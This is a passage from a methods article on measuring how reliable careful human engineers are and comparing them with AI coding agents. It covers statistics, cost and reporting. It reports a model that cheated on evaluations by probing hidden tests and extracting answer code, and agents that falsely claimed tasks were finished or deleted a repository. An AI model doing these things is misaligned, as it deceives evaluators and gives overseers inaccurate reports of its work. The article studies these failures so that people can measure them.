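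*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends writing an analysis plan and calculating the sample size before collecting any human data. It warns that researchers will probably need more people and items than is typical in language research.

### Several attempts by the same person

The numbers so far assume that attempts are independent. Ten attempts by one engineer are not, because a careless engineer is likely to fail several times. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each person makes m attempts, n attempts carry about as much information as

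n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 300 attempts by 30 people are worth 300/1.9, or about 158. If none of them failed, they would support a claim of at least 98.1%, not 99%.

A correlation of 0.1 is plausible. The five engineers described earlier passed 99, 98, 97, 96 and 80 of 100 tasks, and if those scores were their true rates, the correlation would be about 0.09. The amount of information lost depends heavily on how researchers divide the work. At a correlation of 0.1, 300 attempts give about as much information as 250 independent ones if 100 people make three each, but only as much as 77 if ten people make 30 each. Hiring more people costs more because each needs time to prepare.

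Ignoring this problem can make results look far more certain than they are. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the fact that questions about the same passage are related tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical tests of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a study needs four times as many attempts to be as precise as it claims.

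A common remedy is to draw many random samples of people from the data, keeping all of each person's attempts together, and see how much the success rate varies between samples. This doesn't work when nobody has failed, because every sample then has a success rate of 100%. Researchers also can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, so they should take a value from a pilot or an earlier study, use it in the formula above, and report how the result changes with a larger value.

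### Why repeated attempts can't replace varied tasks

Attempts at the same task are also correlated, often more strongly. In the earlier example, one task in ten has a 41% error rate and the others have a 1% error rate, so people fail 5% of the time overall and the intraclass correlation for tasks is 0.3. If 30 people each attempt the same ten tasks, their 300 attempts give about as much information as 31 independent ones, even before accounting for differences between people. With 300 people, the 3,000 attempts give about as much as 33.

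The bigger danger is that the ten tasks include no hard ones, which happens 35% of the time if researchers draw them at random. People would then succeed on about 99% of attempts. With 3,000 attempts, that result would look very precise, but it would be a good measure only of those ten tasks and not of the work they were drawn from.

Testing AI systems has the same limitation. METR runs each AI six times on every task. GPT-5 passed every run on a third of the tasks near its 50% time horizon and failed every run on another third, which implies a correlation of at least about two-thirds between runs of the same task. At that correlation, six runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks.

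METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon requires about 300 diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. It doesn't explain the estimate, but an AI must pass 299 tasks without a failure to support a claim of 99%. Five ranges, from a minute to a working day, would require about 1,500 tasks. METR's March analysis puts its current suite at about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. METR also wants the tasks to be realistic, because otherwise the set might leave out the type of task that the AI would fail in actual use.

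Researchers would need these 1,500 tasks to find the task length at which success falls to 99%. Those who only want to know whether careful people exceed 99% on, say, one-hour repairs could use a single range of task lengths.

Sorting failures by type gives some evidence of whether the tasks were varied enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies how long to test an AI before an unseen type of failure becomes unlikely. An unseen failure can be defined as one that the fixes for earlier failures would not address. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt fails in a new way is the number of failure types that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. If engineers make 300 attempts and six types of failure each occur once, the estimate is about 2%, which is too high to support a claim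 of 99% reliability.

### Why a fitted curve cannot fill the gap

Fitting a curve can estimate the 95% and 99% horizons from fewer tasks, but the estimates depend on the curve's assumed shape. METR's logistic curve has only two parameters, so the 50% and 80% horizons are enough to calculate the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. The table shows four curves that pass through both points. The calculations are illustrative, not METR's own fits.

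| Curve | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5.1 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Logistic, with success never above 99.5% | 4.6 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Logistic, with success never above 99% | 4.1 minutes | None |
| Cauchy, which approaches 100% much more slowly | 1 second | Effectively zero |

METR tried the 99.5% limit because people and AI systems occasionally fail even trivial tasks. The curve with this limit did about as well as the ordinary logistic in METR's checks on unseen tasks. The Cauchy curve is an extreme choice, and was not among those METR singled out as predicting well. But even without it, the 99% horizon could be 19 seconds, 7 seconds or nothing, and we can't tell which is right from results between 50% and 80%.

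According to METR's January note, the two-parameter curve can also give an AI a shorter 80% horizon after it gets better at tasks it usually fails, because both ends of the curve share one slope. METR recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to measure high success rates, but says its own suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

According to Kwa and colleagues, accurate measurement requires many tasks of about the length in question that the AI completes at about the success rate in question. The same is true for a human ceiling. If careful people succeed on 70% of eight-hour tasks and 85% of two-hour tasks, a curve through those points gives only a guess at how often they succeed on ten-minute tasks.

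### Cost and cheaper designs

Each expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123. At that rate, 299 attempts would cost $2.7 million and 2,300 would cost $21 million. Attempts are this expensive mainly because the tasks are long. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Shorter tasks are much cheaper. An attempt that takes two hours, including checks, would cost $240 in wages under the payment schedule given earlier, plus a bonus of up to $1,000. At those rates, 299 attempts would cost at most about $370,000, mostly in bonuses. In the stopping model, the bonus needed to keep someone checking depends on how quickly checks find errors. If checking a short repair finds errors ten times as fast, a $100 bonus has the same effect, and the maximum total falls to about $100,000.

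Costs don't fall in proportion to task length, however. METR reviewed 50 recordings of its baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Practice with the submission system would reduce this. METR also warns that very short tasks are harder to design and to baseline reliably. A 99% success rate on short repairs would also be weak evidence of reliability on long ones.

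Researchers can also save money by stopping early, but only if they plan for it. Suppose they check the results after 59, 93, 124 and 153 attempts, stopping at 59 if all have passed, or at a later check if the earlier table supports a claim of at least 95%. People whose true success rate is just under 95% would then earn the claim about 11% of the time, instead of 5% with a single check, because each check is another chance to pass by luck.

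A simple correction is to allow a 2.5% risk of falsely claiming high reliability at each of two checks. Researchers stop after 72 attempts if all have passed, or after 110 if at most one has failed. This takes 13 to 17 more attempts than the uncorrected plan. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses limits that remain valid however often researchers check the results, and reports that they require only a small multiple of the usual sample. Researchers can always stop when too many attempts have failed for the plan to succeed, since stopping then cannot produce a false claim of high reliability, but they should still publish the result.

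A lower limit on the human success rate may be enough to show that people are more reliable than an AI. If careful engineers pass 59 attempts without a failure and an AI fails 20 of 200 similar tasks, the engineers succeed at least 95% of the time and the AI at most about 93%, each at 95% confidence. The engineers are more reliable, whether their true rate is 96% or 99.9%. Showing that an AI is more reliable than people requires an upper limit on the human rate, because the true rate could be much higher than the lower limit. If the people never failed, that upper limit is 100%.

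### What to report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers much of what readers need to judge a human baseline. At a minimum, developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications and their performance. For full credit, they must also explain how they recruited participants and report the uncertainty of the human result. They should disclose any important differences between the human test and the AI's, such as participants answering only the questions in their own field. The standard also requires developers to report the uncertainty of the AI's score and, for full credit, the number of runs.

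Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped to write this standard, compared three reports from spring 2025 with it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports, which predate the standard, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a test of practical virology knowledge, only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals, and it was the only one without a human baseline. Readers therefore could not judge from any of the reports whether the difference between the model and the experts could be due to chance.

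When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Gemini's results, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was uneven on the virology test, where the experts had to identify every correct answer but the model only had to pick one. None of the three reports stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Three reports from one season are too few to describe current practice, and the reviewers thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

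A report of a human ceiling needs details that the standard does not emphasize, including what happened to excluded attempts, how many attempts each person and task contributed, and when the researchers planned to stop collecting data. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* also recommends sharing anonymized raw data and the analysis code, which would let readers apply different exclusions. The table shows an example report for an invented study.

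| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| People | 30 engineers with at least five years' experience in Python, recruited through a public advertisement |
| Tasks | 300 repairs from 60 projects, each taking 30 to 90 minutes before checks |
| Division of the work | Ten attempts per person, one per task |
| All assigned attempts | 291 of 300 passed (97.0%) |
| After exclusions fixed in advance | 289 of 294 passed (98.3%); the six excluded attempts, two of which passed, were by people without a required skill |
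| Uncertainty for all assigned attempts | About 93% to 99% at 95% confidence, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.1 |
| Individual results | Passes and failures for each engineer, without names |
| Stopping plan | 300 attempts, with no early checks |
| Conditions | The full instructions, pay, tools and time limit, with the hours people spent working and checking |
| Differences from the AI's test | People could ask the study team questions; the AI could not |
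| Result required for the claim | A lower limit of at least 95%, which the study did not reach |

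## Running the AI under matching conditions and reading the result

To measure a human ceiling, researchers instruct people to be careful, pay them for it and give them the tools to do it. If they then give the AI only a one-line prompt and a small budget, the comparison favours people, just as using hurried contractors as the baseline favours the AI.

### What has to match

The table adapts the conditions for careful engineers to an AI that repairs the same bugs.

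| Condition | Careful engineers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Submit after two complete checks in a row find nothing | The same text, published with any other instructions the AI receives |
| Tools | The project's own tests, no AI assistant | The same tests, no access to the published fix |
| Questions | The study team answers as the person who reported the bug | The same written answers |
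| Submissions | One | One, however many attempts the AI makes first |
| Doubt | Mark the repair "not confident" unless its chance of passing is above 95% | The same labels and threshold |
| Budget | A time limit that almost nobody reaches | A limit on money or computing that few runs reach |

Matching the instruction takes some care because a model runs inside software, called a harness, that gives it tools and often adds its own instructions. In *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a test in which coding agents rebuild moving physical scenes, the recorded prompt for OpenAI's Codex harness already included an instruction to "proactively run tests, lint and do whatever you need" to complete the task. An AI given supposedly ordinary instructions may therefore have been told to be careful, and readers can't tell unless researchers publish the whole prompt.

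Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found that many models still did worse when only the phrasing changed. Researchers could therefore run the AI with several versions of the careful instruction and report the spread, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

A budget can be too small without anyone noticing. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text that models read and write. *UltraHorizon* (2025), which tests agents on long exploration tasks, found that some models submitted too early and others too late, so it tested them under two conditions, with a fixed number of steps and with no restriction. A reliability study could likewise report two success rates for the AI, one when it stops on its own and one with a budget so large that increasing it further makes no difference. The second rate is closer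 to what a human ceiling measures.

The bonus for honest doubt has no equivalent for an AI, so researchers have to state the 95% threshold in the prompt. How useful the resulting labels are depends on calibration and discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measured by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and discrimination is whether it reports higher confidence on successes than on failures. An AI that succeeds on 95% of repairs and reports 95% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which repairs to send to someone else. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks.

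### Do AI systems also stop too early?

Kwa and colleagues classed 16 of 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as premature abandonment. For an older version of GPT-4, the count was 8 of 31. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the difference doesn't show that it gave up more readily.

Newer agents still stop with work unfinished. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long cases in which they act for patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) were false. However, further experiments suggested that agents failed mainly because they did not find the route to a solution, so telling an agent to keep going may not help if it can't find out what is missing.

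On software repairs, agents more often keep working after they have succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of each run and later scored each version on SWE-bench's hidden tests. In successful runs by the study's two main models, typically 35–60% of the steps came after the first version that passed, and the agents spent most of those steps on checks. Two 2026 commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, showed the same delay.

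Those extra steps may be reasonable, since an agent can't see the hidden tests. An engineer who follows the careful instruction will also spend hours checking a repair that already works. But in 1–8% of runs that reached a passing version, the agent broke it with later edits and submitted a failing one, so the clause about keeping every working version applies to an AI as well.

A more common weakness is that the checks miss errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks completed by typing commands. They used AI judges to find the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, then rebuilt that solution and scored it. The agents then checked their work 99.5% of the time. They detected 61% of the faulty solutions and repaired 49% of the ones they detected. The detection rate is close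 to the 60% average for people inspecting spreadsheets in Panko's review, although the tasks are too different for a real comparison.

When an agent's checks found nothing wrong, its solution was correct only about 52% of the time, partly because most first solutions were wrong. If 95% of first solutions had been right and the checks had been equally accurate, solutions that passed the checks would have been correct about 98% of the time.

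### What instructions, critics and extra attempts add

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of remedies, covering 17 ways of making agents verify their work. Seven coding models attempted each task three times, on about 30 tasks selected from each of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without any of the remedies, the models succeeded on 55% of Terminal-Bench runs and 71% of SWE-bench Verified runs.

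| Remedy | Change on Terminal-Bench | Change on SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, in the system prompt | +3.3 points | +3.9 points | 0.94–1.08 times |
| The same instruction, in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 | 0.93–1.03 times |
| Rejecting the agent's claim to have finished | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 times |
| Review by a separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 times |

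The system prompt holds instructions that apply to every user request. The critic was a cheaper model that saw the task and the agent's changes, ran its own checks, and returned its findings for the agent to act on. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern that missed dates placed before an internet address, an order that only the critic's tests covered.

A plain instruction to verify seems to help only a little. The gains of 3.3 and 3.9 points are not much larger than the difference of several points that chance alone could produce with roughly 600 runs per average. The critic's gains are harder to attribute to chance because all four versions of the review improved both averages. Instructions can also do harm, as when one model told to verify deleted a repository to prepare for another test and failed a task that it passed without the instruction.

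A stricter stopping rule has similar limits. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that required evidence before an agent could finish. When agents started from incomplete work, the rule cut premature finishes from 40 of 66 runs to none, but the agents recovered from the fault in only 18 of the 66 runs.

Letting the AI work longer within a run can help if the original limit was too low. When *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the turn limit from 25 to 150, its main model's success rate rose to 61.4%. Checking each step is less promising. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a verifier choose among several candidate actions at every step raised success on coding tasks from 75.5% to about 76% and more than doubled the cost.

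How much extra attempts help depends on how the system chooses among them. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) had GPT-5.4 make up to 16 attempts in a simulation, which also scored the predicted outcomes. Choosing the best-scoring attempt raised success from 52% to 79% on τ-bench and from 52% to 65% on AppWorld, another agent benchmark. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports smaller gains, of 1.1 to 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench, from choosing among three attempts. According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), three attempts by the model Kimi K2.6 gained 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench at three times the cost, while a single run of a better model cost less and gained more.

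Voting can even lower the success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents proposed several next actions and took the most common one. On one set of web tasks, ten proposals raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty did no better. On another, success fell from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because differently worded proposals for the same action split the vote. Software repairs would have this problem too, since two correct repairs rarely use identical code.

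All these systems started well below 95%, and a remedy that helps at that level may not help near the ceiling. Suppose an AI already has a correct repair 97% of the time and makes one more round of checks and edits. If that round breaks 1% of the correct repairs, it has to fix about a third of the faulty ones to keep the success rate from falling. At the average rates that Luo and colleagues found, it would fix 30% (0.61 × 0.49), and the success rate would fall very slightly. Those rates come from harder tasks and may be too low for this case. Still, researchers should choose the AI's checking procedure on separate practice tasks instead of assuming that more checking is better.

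### One worker or a team

A developer might run a model five times on each bug and submit the repair that wins a vote. Five engineers working this way would be a team, so the fairest human baseline is the success rate of a team that attempts or reviews the work.

A sensible rule is to treat one continuous run, including all the checks it makes on itself, as one worker, and to treat several separate runs, or a run with a separate critic, as a team. Each separate run starts without any memory of the others, whereas an engineer who repairs the same bug five times remembers her first attempt and may bring the same assumptions to the code even after a night's rest. Runs of one model do share the same training, though, so they could all misread the report in the same way.

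An employer can still compare an AI system that votes across several runs with a single careful engineer, since those may be the two options on offer. The report should then give the number of runs and include all of them in the AI's cost. Some commercial products may run several attempts internally, so researchers can only treat each of those products as one system and report its price.

Whatever setup is used, the AI must choose its submission without access to the hidden tests. If the researchers use those tests to pick the best of 16 attempts, they are measuring whether the AI can solve the task at least once in 16 attempts rather than how reliably it does so.

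Dividing a task among agents is different from repeating it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) let a lead agent delegate parts of a program to other agents. Teams of GPT-5.6 agents outperformed a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Leads that kept working alongside the other agents often acted on partial results or ended the task before everyone had finished, which lowered scores by about 6 points. Instructing leads to collect every report first eliminated this loss.

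### The same average with different failures

GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% time horizon, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, the same as that of an imaginary AI with an even chance on every task.

| | GPT-5's pattern | An even chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
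| Outcome consistency, averaging (2p − 1)² | 0.67 | 0 |
| Majority of three attempts correct | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| At least one correct, with unlimited attempts | 67% | 100% |

Extra attempts help the consistent system much less, because it keeps failing the same third of the tasks. But its users could learn which tasks those are and give them to a person.

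Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton included consistency as one of the four dimensions in their study. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 tasks and on 26 τ-bench tasks, excluding 24 others that contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the researchers rephrased the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. Over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

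We can learn little from this finding about whether the AI systems were less reliable than people, because the protocol tested only AI agents. Careful people might also give different answers on different days, or misread a rephrased request. The overall score also covers much more than results. Getting the same outcome each time counts for only a ninth of it, while taking similar steps and using similar resources together count for another two-ninths, so an engineer who fixes a bug in a different way each time would lose points too.

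When an AI's average success rate is close to 100%, its outcome consistency must also be high. At an average success rate of 97%, outcome consistency must be at least 0.88, and at 99% it must be at least 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate system would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tests. A human ceiling is meant for highly accurate systems, and for these it is more useful to ask what the remaining failures have in common than to measure outcome consistency.

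Researchers can't measure people's consistency in quite the same way, because an engineer who repeats a repair will remember the first attempt. Instead, they can compare people's results on several similar bugs, or measure how often different people fail to fix the same bug.

### How cheating changes the count

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

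| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

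The rule matters even more at high success rates. Suppose an AI repairs 90 of 100 bugs honestly, cheats on six, and fails four. Its success rate is 90% if researchers count cheating as failure, 95.7% if they discard the six attempts, and 96% if they count them as successes. Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for measuring reliability, because a repair written to fool the tests doesn't give an employer working code. Discarding the attempts can inflate the success rate almost as much as accepting them, because the AI may have cheated on tasks it couldn't do.

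Researchers should hold human participants to the same rule as the AI and check for violations just as thoroughly. METR searches AI runs by hand, by keyword and with language models, and several reviewers then examine the flagged runs. If researchers search only the AI's logs this closely, an engineer who secretly uses a forbidden assistant will pass. They should review the human and AI recordings in the same way, without knowing the result if possible.

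The instructions must also define cheating. METR notes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat. An engineer who finds a test file in the project would normally read it, and an AI that does so hasn't clearly broken a rule unless the instructions forbid it.

### A full comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A payments company supplies 600 bugs, and researchers randomly assign 400 engineers to ordinary or careful conditions. Each engineer attempts three repairs, so each group attempts every bug once. The AI also attempts each bug once, under the careful instruction. A failure is severe if the repair would have moved customers' money wrongly. Before seeing any results, the researchers decide to call the AI "no worse than" careful engineers if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −2 percentage points.

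| | Ordinary engineers | Careful engineers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 528 | 583 | 576 |
| Passed by breaking the rules | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Successes out of 600 | 528 (88.0%) | 582 (97.0%) | 570 (95.0%) |
| 95% interval | 84.9–90.6% | 95.1–98.2% | 93.0–96.5% |
| Cost per attempt | $240 | $1,500 | $30 |
| Cost per correct repair | $273 | $1,546 | $32 |
| Severe failures | 12 | 2 | 9 |
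| Other failures | 60 | 16 | 21 |

The human intervals allow for an intraclass correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same engineer. The cost per correct repair is the total cost divided by the number of successes, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

| Claim | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| The AI is more reliable than ordinary engineers | Yes, by 3.7 to 10.3 points |
| The AI is no worse than careful engineers | No, it could be 4.3 points worse |
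| The AI is less reliable than careful engineers | No, it could be 0.3 points better |
| Careful engineers succeed at least 95% of the time | Yes, narrowly |
| The AI succeeds at least 95% of the time | No, its rate could be 93% |
| The AI is cheaper per correct repair | Yes, by a factor of almost 50 |

The study is too small to settle the second and third claims, so neither is supported, and it would be wrong to report that the AI "matched" careful engineers. If the AI had succeeded on 588 repairs (98%), its success rate could be anywhere from 0.9 percentage points below the engineers' to 2.9 points above. That result would support the claim that the AI is no worse than the engineers, but not that it is more reliable.

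Careful engineers fail only 3% of the time, so a two-point margin would let the AI fail 5% of the time, or two-thirds more often. A one-point margin would allow only a third more failures. If the AI and the engineers both had a true success rate of 97%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent attempts from each side for a good chance of showing that the AI is within the two-point margin, and about 4,600 for the one-point margin. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can set it wide enough for almost any AI to pass.

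Success rates also don't show how severe the failures are. Nine of the AI's 30 failures are severe, compared with two of the careful engineers' 18. With only 11 severe failures in total, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep severity out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but disastrous failures. On τ-bench, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

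The company can combine cost and severity by putting a price on each failure. If a minor failure costs $1,000 and a severe one $100,000, the average repair, including those losses, costs $1,565 with the AI and $1,860 with careful engineers. If a severe failure costs $500,000, the averages rise to $7,565 and $3,193. The AI is cheaper if a severe failure costs less than about $125,000, but that threshold is based on only 11 severe failures and could easily be far off.
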